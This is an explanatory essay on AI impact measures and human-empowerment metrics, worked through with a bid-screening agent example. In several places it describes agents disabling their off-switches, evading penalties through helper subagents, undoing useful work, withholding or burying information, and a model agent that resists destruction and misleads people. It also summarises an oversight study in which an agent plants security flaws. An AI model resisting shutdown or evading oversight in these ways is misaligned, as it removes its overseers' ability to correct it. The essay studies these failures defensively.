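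Turner and colleagues generated 30 goals at random instead of choosing such helpful ones, and in one test five were enough. Random goals work if the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. For example, an agent that breaks down can no longer achieve any of them. Turner later said on the podcast AXRP that in 2019 he had only this kind of intuition and no formal explanation. The set of goals resembles Kreps's list of possible future tastes, in which a menu is valuable if it serves many of them. Unlike quasi-option value, this method doesn't require a forecast of what anyone will learn.

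### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five grids, each with one obvious way to go wrong:

- Crate: the agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner.
- Person: it should reach its goal without bumping into someone who is pacing up and down.
- Off-switch: it should let itself be switched off, even though disabling the switch would let it finish the task.
- Vase: it should save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and not put it back afterwards.
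- Pallet: it should reach its goal without stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| AUP | None |
| AUP without looking ahead | Off-switch |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Off-switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |

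The table is stronger evidence about the effects of design choices than about which method is better. The version of relative reachability tested penalised only losses and compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices instead.

### What to compare an action with

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent can be penalized for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. Similarly, an agent collecting roofing bids would have a reason to stop contractors from withdrawing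 their own bids if it compared everything with Monday morning, when it started work.

The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline may lead the agent to undo its own useful work. When the agent rescues a vase from the belt, the vase is intact but would be broken in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for the difference at every step. It can collect the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

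AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares taking the next action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives a penalty once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, it also has no reason to undo harm it has already set in motion.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show this with an agent that has to open the door of a house to go to a shop. Unless the agent closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Turner agreed in the interview that closing it could even add to the penalty, because doing so changes the default outcome.

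This matters when an agent sets a trigger for a later action. Suppose that on Monday the roofing agent schedules the 28 rejection notices to go out on Wednesday, and on Tuesday the official mentions a new requirement. Sending the notices is now the default, so under a stepwise baseline the agent isn't penalized for letting them go out and might be penalized for cancelling them. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

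Krakovna and colleagues (2020) return to comparing against a world in which the agent never acted. They accept that the agent may then undo some of its own actions, since closing the door is desirable. To stop it from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, the designer can reward it for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for taking the vase off the belt. The designer must then say which effects are part of the task, which seems more reasonable than having to list everything the agent must not do.

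Their method gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. To prevent interference, it gives no extra credit for tasks that would have been impossible anyway. If a future task would take $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ steps from the baseline, the bonus in a predictable world is

$$\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}).$$

Saving the sushi therefore gains the agent nothing. They also give a test for interference: if any behaviour earns more than the baseline behaviour once the reward for the main task is removed, the bonus itself gives the agent a reason to interfere. They prove that their bonus gives no such reason in a predictable world. Chance makes this harder. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should accept that accident but avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times.

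In four small grids, an exact version of the method caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. A neural network that approximated it was less reliable. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, which was too big for the exact version, the network caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without any bonus.

### Gains, losses and delays

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's attainable utility as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects to be switched off after the next step has almost no attainable utility by default, so disabling the switch is a large gain. If only losses counted, the agent could disable it without penalty.

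The drawback is that this method penalises useful gains as much as losses. If the action in the worked example had raised the Q-values to 8, 13 and 6, the penalty would still have been 6. A roofing agent that persuaded a contractor to extend a price guarantee might receive as large a penalty as one that let the guarantee lapse. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) make the same objection in general terms. To prevent foreclosure, it would be better to penalise only losses to the official and to limit the agent's own power separately.

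Delayed effects cause a different failure. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling it now has a Q-value of $1/(1 - \gamma) = 250$. Doing nothing for one step still has a Q-value of 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although disabling the switch makes a difference of about 250. This is why the version of AUP that doesn't look ahead failed the off-switch test.

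The remedy is a rollout, in which the agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it acted and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. In the house example, a rollout does penalize the agent for the vase when it opens the door. But the agent has to open the door to get to the shop, and the penalty is the same whether or not it means to close the door afterwards. A rollout can also miss effects that appear after it ends. For example, a one-day rollout would miss the effect of a rejection notice if the contractor takes two days to find other work.

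### A larger test

The five grids had dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and any green cells it disturbs along the way count as side effects.

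The experiment used only one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved around at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal, so nobody had to tell the agent that green cells mattered. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
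|---|---|---|
| Create patterns (easy) | 28% as many | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 111% as much |

It is impressive that such an uninformative goal helped at all, but the results are uneven. Agents with a simpler penalty on any change to the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks, though they earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changed by itself, they usually earned nothing. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. When they raised the weight on AUP's penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

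### From grids to language models

These experiments are now of historical interest, because a language model that handles bids has no table of states, and nobody can work out its best possible future behaviour for each of 30 goals. Later work has mostly kept the comparison with a cautious baseline and replaced the rest of the method.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models that each review a proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between the scores of the action and those of a safe fallback. They also adjust $\lambda$ as the agent works:

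$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action turned out to be harmful and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel a harmful one, which is how the long-run rate settles at no more than one in 20.

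The test used 300 programming tasks in which a strong agent sometimes had instructions to add a security flaw to its most thorough solution. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed solution in 5.0% of tasks, but it lost most of the extra useful work. It solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for always using the safe fallback and 29.0% for always taking the most thorough solution, which was flawed 55% of the time. The method also requires someone to report whether each action did harm. If an agent drops a good bid that the official never hears about, nobody will report it and $\lambda$ will fall.

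Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts AUP to an agent that can't see the full state and must average over its beliefs about it. Avoiding impact ranks fourth of the agent's five objectives, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, but ahead of the task itself. In the original AUP, a large enough task reward can outweigh any penalty, whereas Nayebi sets the weights so that the task reward can't outweigh the safety objectives.

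*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) is a new test of language-model agents in simulated worlds where merely reading something can prevent a change that the agent needs to make later. Most tests of side effects cover only actions that alter a record, but a city might need to check reading too. Suppose contractors may correct their bids only until the city opens them. Reading a bid early would end the contractor's chance to correct it, even though a list of harmless tools would include "read". A penalty based on what remains attainable could catch this, because it doesn't depend on the type of action.

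Turner has become less hopeful about using such penalties to control very powerful systems. In the AXRP interview, he said competing developers would be under pressure to allow their systems a little more impact each time. He still thought the penalties could be practical for stopping ordinary robots from breaking things.

### Whose options the penalty protects

In all the AUP experiments, the penalty uses Q-values that measure what the agent could achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent can sometimes escape such a penalty by creating a helper whose abilities the penalty doesn't count. A city that uses several agents should therefore measure their combined effect on the official.

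Filan asked Turner why AUP measures the robot's loss when a broken vase matters because a person can no longer use it. Turner answered that a big part of the reason is convenience, because the designer knows which actions a robot can take, whereas a person's possible actions are hard to specify. He added that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing.

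That argument is reasonable when people get what they want mainly through the robot, but it is much weaker in a workflow, where the official needs contractors, colleagues and time. Suppose the roofing agent's auxiliary goals are to summarise documents, draw up schedules and compare prices, with Q-values of 8, 9 and 4. After sending 28 rejection notices, it can still summarise and schedule as well as before but has slightly fewer live prices to compare, so the values become 8, 9 and 3.8. The scaled penalty is 0.2 divided by 21, or about 0.01, and almost any gain in tidiness outweighs it. But if the official would have chosen one of the 28 rejected bids, worth 10 to the city, and the best remaining bid is worth 6, the official has lost 40% of what was attainable.

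Better-chosen auxiliary goals would help when an action makes a bid infeasible. With "keep bid 17 live" on the list, the agent would register the loss of bid 17, as it would if it used relative reachability over every state. But whether an option is open also depends on the official's knowledge, time and authority, and the agent's abilities can be a poor guide to these.

If the agent leaves a contractor's two-summer offer out of the file, none of its own Q-values change, because it has read the offer and can still use it. If it delivers the file on Thursday afternoon instead of Tuesday, the official loses two days of reading time, while the agent could reread all 40 bids in minutes. If the agent's account can reverse a rejection but the official has to ask a committee, the rejection looks easy to undo from the agent's side. The no-op baseline makes the first two cases worse, because not mentioning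 an offer and not sending a file are both ways of doing nothing.

Other researchers have criticised the same feature. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) made the point earlier and proposed rewarding an agent for what others can expect to achieve. In one of its examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The agent can still do everything it could before, but anyone else who needs the tool has to wait.

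## Measuring what humans, not the agent, can still achieve

Attainable utility preservation can miss what the official loses, so the natural fix is to track the official's abilities instead of the agent's. This is harder because those abilities depend on what the official might want and what they would do to get it, both of which are uncertain to the agent.

### Non-obstruction

Turner later proposed a standard of this kind, called non-obstruction. Take a set of goals $\mathcal{G}$ that a person might have. An AI system is non-obstructive with respect to the set if, for every goal in it, the person does at least as well with the system on as with it off:

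$$V_P(\text{on}) \geq V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{G}.$$

$V_P$ is how well things would turn out, by the standards of $P$, if the person wanted $P$ and acted accordingly. It doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, so it applies equally well to a tool that has none, such as a spreadsheet.

Suppose the official has to read a bid to learn its guarantee, payment terms and noise level, and has time to read 12 of the 40. Without the agent, the official has a 30% chance of finding the best bid on any one of these points. The agent then draws up a shortlist of 12 based on guarantees and payment terms, which leaves out the quietest bid.

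| If the official wanted | Chance of finding the best bid, agent off | Agent on |
|---|---|---|
| The longest guarantee | 30% | 100% |
| The easiest payment terms | 30% | 100% |
| The least noise | 30% | 0% |

The average chance rises from 30% to 67%, but the agent obstructs an official who wants a quiet roof.

The result also depends on the person's skill. A shortlist that contains the best bid on each point 90% of the time helps an official who can read only twelve bids, but obstructs a colleague who would have read all 40 and found the best one every time.

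### Objections to non-obstruction

Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, objected that the rule allows no trade-offs. A list with one number for each goal can represent an agent's effect on a person's prospects. If the agent can produce either (+1, 0, ..., 0) or (−1, +10, ..., +10), it must choose the first, because the second makes one goal slightly harder to achieve. The shortlist above breaks the rule for the same reason, though many officials would be glad to have it.

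The rule can even stop the agent from sharing useful information. Suppose the official is about to sign for a bid that is ideal on price but only 40% as good as it could be on noise, which the official hasn't thought about. The agent knows of a much quieter bid that is 99% as good on price. A strict reading of the rule forbids the agent from mentioning it, because the official would probably switch, and an official who cared only about price would end up 1% worse off.

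Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and Collman agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. For example, the agent might have to preserve at least 98% of what the person could attain without it, for every goal. The quieter bid would then pass, but a bid 97% as good on price would fail, however quiet it was. Collman wanted a principled way to set the margin but didn't have one. Small losses can also build up. If "off" means switching the agent off now, and the city repeats the comparison before each step, 34 steps that each preserve 98% leave about half of what the person could attain at the start.

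Collman's deeper worry was that, without the AI system, people might become very good at pursuing a goal they had chosen by mistake. A non-obstructive system would then have to protect their success at that goal, even if everyone later regretted it. Turner doubted that people's abilities would be so uneven, but agreed that non-obstruction protects whatever people would be especially good at achieving, and that we should want more than it requires.

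The baseline also causes simpler problems. If the city would otherwise use a rival product that also drops the quiet bid, an agent that drops it counts as obstructing nothing. Collman considered comparing the agent with a person who knows everything the agent knows, which would remove its reason to withhold information, but came to think this would fail too. An agent could bury the quiet bid on page 900 of an appendix, where a fully informed official would know to look but the real official would not.

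Turner also conceded that several non-obstructive agents may behave badly as a group. One agent might delete a bid from the archive because there is a copy in the inbox, while another deletes the inbox copy because there is one in the archive. Together they would destroy the bid, even though each agent would pass a test on its own.

Turner's general reply was that non-obstruction is a way to understand why people want AI systems they can correct, and that nobody should expect an agent to compute it. That is fair, but a city that wants to check its agent needs something it can compute. A table like the one above could still be useful if it covered a few goals and a person decided which losses were acceptable. The strict rule allows no loss on any listed goal, which seems too demanding.

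### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) took a second approach in *Empowerment*, looking for a single measure of how much control an animal or robot has, whatever its goal. They drew on the board game Othello, where having more available moves tends to be an advantage. Counting moves isn't enough in general, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. They therefore used channel capacity, the information-theory term for the most information a sender can get through a noisy line.

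Here the "sender" is a sequence of actions $A$, and the "receiver" is what the actor perceives some steps later, $Y$. Empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; Y),$$

where $I(A; Y)$ is the number of bits that $Y$ reveals about $A$ on average, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a predictable world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the actor can bring about and tell apart. If the official has four buttons and each hires a different contractor, empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons hire the same contractor, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If every button hires a contractor at random, it is zero.

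Empowerment is an attractive measure for an agent that doesn't know what the official wants, but it counts every distinguishable outcome, including ones nobody cares about. In an early example from Klyubin and colleagues, a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light would keep both the flash and its eyes, even if the flash were useless.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how badly this can go wrong. In their example, a person has three steps and might have any of four goals. A robot can set things up in one of two ways:

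- The person can flip any one of seven switches at each step, or leave them alone, but can't reach any of the goals. There are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, so empowerment is 9 bits.
- The switches are frozen, but the person can reach whichever goal they want. They can do so at any of the three steps, or not at all, which makes 13 histories and about 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment picks the switches. With more switches or more steps, the gap grows without limit. An office version would be a screen that lets the official sort, colour and annotate all 40 bids but approve only the first.

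### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring goals back in without asking which one the person really has. The paper appeared in August and continues work they began in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal $g$ on a list, let $C_g$ be the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. With the exponent that Heitzig and Potham recommend, the person's power in bits is

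$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{2}.$$

Suppose each goal is to hire one particular contractor, and ignore delay.

| What the official can get | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four bids, for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Either of two bids, for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| One bid, for certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Any of four bids, each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| One of four bids at random, whatever the official does | 0.25 | −2 bits |

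In the full theory, every state of the world satisfies at least one goal, so power never falls below zero, but these sums omit that condition.

This measure, unlike a measure of the agent's abilities, responds to all four conditions for an open option. If the official never hears of the two-summer offer, the chance of getting it falls to zero even though the contractor is still willing. Delay also lowers the measure. If every bid takes an extra step to obtain and each step multiplies $C_g$ by 0.9, the official loses about 0.3 bits, regardless of the number of bids.

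Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The first four together imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal:

- Only the probabilities matter, not which goal has which probability.
- Power rises continuously as any goal becomes more attainable.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.

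A fifth axiom holds that power increases when probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A sixth holds that discounting everything equally never changes a ranking. Together, these two imply that each term has the form $C_g^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta$ above 1. The seventh holds that power adds across two unrelated situations, which produces the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham argue for $\zeta = 2$ mainly by symmetry, since the axioms don't require it. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, so a person who faces the same outcomes but leaves everything to chance should have $-\log_2 k$ bits, and only $\zeta = 2$ gives that result. The axioms don't fully determine the formula for $C_g$ either, and Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the simplest form pragmatic.

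The first axiom is the easiest to dispute. When every option is certain, the measure is the logarithm of the number of options. If the list treats each bid as a separate goal, the measure therefore has the same problem with near-identical bids as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule.

The fifth axiom seems reasonable in Heitzig and Potham's example, where two certain options replace two coin tosses. But the fourth row of the table has the same score as the third, so an agent could permanently rule out three bids and guarantee the fourth without lowering the official's power. Someone worried about foreclosure should be reluctant to accept that result.

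Applying the measure to the shortlist shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the 40 bids suits a different need, and the official has to read a bid to find out which. Without the agent, the official can read twelve bids, so the chance of meeting any given need is 0.3. The sum of squares is $40 \times 0.09 = 3.6$, which gives $\log_2 3.6$, or 1.85 bits. With the agent's shortlist of twelve, the official can meet twelve needs for certain and the other 28 not at all, which gives $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits. By this measure the agent has nearly doubled the official's power, but it fails non-obstruction for 28 goals.

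The whole gain comes from the preference for reliability. If $\zeta$ were 1, both sums would be 12 and the shortlist would make no difference. A city that wants to use the measure should therefore decide how much it values certain success over a small chance of success, rather than let an argument from symmetry settle it.

Heitzig and Potham also find that an agent trying to increase this kind of power would ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting the intended option is 0.891. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958. An agent that maximised empowerment in Klyubin's sense would have no reason to ask, because that measure leaves out human error.

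In one model, the agent usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such an agent might mislead people about each other's behaviour when this helps those people reach their goals. Both are reasons to prefer using the formula to check an agent over giving it to the agent as a goal.

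### When one person's options cost another's

So far we have considered only one person's choices. But a roof also involves a head teacher who needs the building, a finance committee and the contractors, and an agent working for the official can take options away from any of them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. An AI assistant helps only the user. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with its value with an assistant that acted at random.

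They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
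| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues think the 96% figure arose because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to get rid of it. The assistant in the other column had learned to expect random movement from the bystander, so it had less reason to interfere. In other layouts, the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal or built a narrow passage and stood in it. None of this required hostility, because the training objective didn't include the bystander.

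The other figures are harder to interpret. Any decrease counts, however small, so a rate near 50% doesn't establish that helping a user tends to harm bystanders. The baseline is also odd, because it is an assistant that moves boxes at random. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start. The random assistant will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as doing harm, even though it forecloses nothing the bystander could have done without an assistant.

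Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts, and in 106 of them the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Weighting both people equally was arbitrary, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to favour.

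Heitzig and Potham do take a position on weights. RAND's coalition metrics count who can settle a decision, but their formula combines how much each person $h$ can achieve, $W_h$, into a single number:

$$-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}.$$

The positive parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, two people who share 4 bits of power equally score 1. A split of 3 and 1 scores 0.68, and a split of 4 and 0 scores −0.09.

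This protection can be very strong. Suppose the official and the head teacher can each choose between two options, so each has 1 bit. The agent books the summer for the roof, which leaves the head teacher with one option, but makes every bid available to the official. With $\xi = 1$, no gain for the official can make up for the head teacher's loss. With $\xi = 2$, even unlimited gains for three other people who started with 1 bit each could not make up for it. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

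The formula also treats everyone alike, which is doubtful inside an organisation. Suppose the agent holds back its 28 rejection notices until the survey is done, and the wait leaves each contractor with one option instead of two. With $\xi = 1$, the official's gain can't outweigh the loss to even one contractor, so under the formula the agent should send the notices immediately. But the city gave the decision to the official and owes the contractors something narrower, such as a fair hearing and a prompt answer. The list of people also has to be fixed in advance, because every additional person lowers the total and an agent could improve its score by leaving the head teacher out.

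Non-obstruction does not easily resolve conflicts between people. If the rule must hold for each person separately, and the official and the head teacher both want the only free week, then whoever would have got it without the agent can veto any other arrangement.

### What an agent would need to know

The measures require different information, and none of them comes free.

| Measure | About goals | About behaviour |
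|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | A list of goals, and how good each outcome is for each of them | What the person would do for each goal, with and without the agent |
| Empowerment | Nothing | Which actions the person has, and how the rest of the world responds |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | A list of goals, but not which one is real | What the person would do for each goal |

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about people in general, so that nobody has to collect data about a particular official. But whoever writes the list can change the score. Suppose it has four goals (felt, slate, metal and quiet work) and the official can attain all of them, which gives a score of 2 bits. If the agent drops the quiet bid, the score falls to 1.58 bits. If the agent also splits "felt" into five shades, the official has seven attainable goals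 and the score rises to 2.81 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, to avoid a separate list. The score would then depend in the same way on how finely the agent's model divides up the world.

Mistakes about behaviour can be just as serious. An agent can read 40 bids in minutes. If it assumes that the official can too, it will put the official's power at $\log_2 40$, or 5.32 bits, when all 40 bids are in the folder. The true figure in the earlier example was 1.85 bits. The agent would wrongly conclude that a shortlist reduces the official's power and that handing over 40 unread files preserves it. An agent that underestimates a fast reader makes the opposite mistake, and its shortlist takes 1.74 bits from someone who could have used all 40 bids.

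The choice of measure matters even in simple settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments and ranked the 50 situations in each twice, once by empowerment and once by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's power. The two rankings put roughly four out of five pairs in the same order. The simulation favoured agreement, because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and there were no useless switches.

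They also suggest something that an organisation could calculate from its records. It needs two figures: how often people achieved the goal they were pursuing, $\bar{P}$, and the average number of goals on the list that an outcome satisfied, $\bar{K}$. If there are $N$ goals, $\bar{K}/N$ is how often an outcome would satisfy a goal by chance. Assuming that each goal is equally likely, the following is a lower limit on how many bits an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened:

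$$\bar{P} \log_2 \frac{\bar{P}}{\bar{K}/N} + (1 - \bar{P}) \log_2 \frac{1 - \bar{P}}{1 - \bar{K}/N}.$$

Suppose a city lists eight needs and a typical purchase satisfies two of them. If officials get what they want 80% of the time, the limit is 0.96 bits. If that rate falls to 40% after the city introduces an agent, the limit drops to 0.08 bits, which suggests that the officials' wishes have much less influence on the result.

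The number is easy to misread without the success rate, so the city has to look at both. If officials never got what they wanted, the number would be 0.42 bits, higher than at a 40% success rate, because consistently getting the wrong thing also reveals what a person wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the number for monitoring and warn against training a system on it, since that would corrupt the measurement.

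Someone also has to record what each official was trying to get, ideally before the agent produces a file. Even then, the records include only goals people thought to pursue. If officials stop asking for quiet roofs because no quiet bids reach them, their success rate may look excellent. Heitzig and Potham's formula would include the chance of getting a quiet roof, but as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, records can't show the chance of achieving a goal nobody pursued.

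Methods for language models avoid some of these difficulties by measuring something simpler. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes how to train a writing or coding assistant from existing human text, without inferring anyone's goals. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of text is. The assistant learns to complete the longest stretch that is predictable enough and then stop, so it writes the boilerplate and the person makes the design decisions. Under certain assumptions, the method calculates an approximate upper limit on the empowerment of each completion.

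A roofing agent could work similarly, filling in forms until it reaches a point where different officials would make different choices. This seems the most practical of these ideas, but a predictable choice can still be important. If the city's officials have always taken the lowest price, an agent could confidently predict that choice and make it for them, even when an official would have been the first to choose differently.

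*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) introduces an estimator that works on text and tests it on agents that browse the web and use tools. It measures the agent's empowerment, so it can't show what the official has lost. But its estimates identify pivotal moments in a run without anyone labeling them. A city could examine those steps first and ask what the official could still do after each one.

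## When a smaller choice set serves the human better

Keeping every option open can lead to a worse decision. The official choosing among the 40 bids is tired, has one afternoon and has never bought a roof before. If one bid is the best, at least 27 of the 28 that the agent drops are bids the official could only have picked by mistake, so on this view dropping them mostly prevents errors. The pupils need a dry classroom and gain nothing from the official's freedom to hire a bad contractor.

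Let $p$ be the chance that the official picks the best bid from the full pile, $c$ the chance that this bid survives the filter, and $s$ the chance that the official picks it from a shortlist that includes it. The filter helps if

$$c \times s > p.$$

With $p = 0.3$, $c = 0.9$ and $s = 0.6$, the shortlist raises the official's chance of choosing the best bid from 30% to 54%, even though the filter removes that bid one time in ten.

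The agent could instead recommend a bid and leave the others open, but this works only if the official can tell when the agent is right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, noted that it was unclear how to guarantee that such advice never lowers people's average accuracy. If people have to choose from a good shortlist, they don't need to judge when to trust the AI.

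### Fighting wildfires with fewer moves

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a forest-fire game that 1,600 people played ten times each. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and on each turn the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, which stays burnt. The fire then spreads at random to neighbouring tiles, and is more likely to spread where there are more trees. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

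An AI limited which burning tiles the player could pick. The researchers had trained it on 150,000 simulated games to estimate a Q-value for each move, meaning how well the rest of the game would go after it. On each turn, the system builds an action set, the set of moves it allows:

1. It rescales the Q-values so that the worst move scores 0 and the best scores 1.
2. It adds a small random boost, $W$, to every score except the best.
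3. It allows the best move and every other move whose boosted score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

In symbols, a move $a$ other than the best is in the set if

$$\tilde{q}(a) + W \geq 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde{q}(a)$ is its rescaled score. Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.4 and 0. If we ignore the boost, the player can choose between two tiles when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, three when $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and all five when $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, only the AI's favourite is left. The number of choices therefore depends on how the AI rates the moves as well as on $\varepsilon$. However, rescaling also stretches small differences. If twelve bids were almost equally good, a small $\varepsilon$ could still remove most of them.

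The best $\varepsilon$ depends on how people play, so someone has to find it by experiment. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each value of $\varepsilon$ is a machine and each complete game is a pull. The algorithm first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and plays four games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It drops any interval whose average result is too far below the best, halves the rest, and plays 16 games at each new midpoint. It repeats this step with 64 games per midpoint, and so on, until it has used its budget.

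The random boost makes it reasonable to drop a whole interval after testing one point, because similar values of $\varepsilon$ then give similar results. Without the boost, a tiny increase in $\varepsilon$ could add the same extra move in many games and change the average score abruptly. The range includes both full freedom and near-complete control by the AI, so if the algorithm finds the best setting, that setting should do at least about as well on average as either.

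At the best setting, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of unaided players and 2.31% better than that of the AI playing alone. The reward subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, so players lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than unaided players.

This is a strong result for narrowing a choice, but the two percentages imply that the AI alone would have lost about 28% fewer tiles than an unaided player, so the player's remaining choice added less than two percentage points to the improvement. That gain was statistically significant, but the researchers measured it at the setting that had done best in the same games, which tends to exaggerate a small gain. They also tested the bandit algorithm on recorded games instead of using it to tune the system live.

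The experiment may still understate what people can contribute, because the AI and the player saw the same board in the game. Straitouri and colleagues hope to use knowledge that people have and software doesn't, such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient. An official who has just met the parents might add much more than a player did. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that a person and a model together beat either alone only if their errors are related in a particular way, and that current models don't naturally meet this condition on real forecasting tasks.

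### People who would have been right alone

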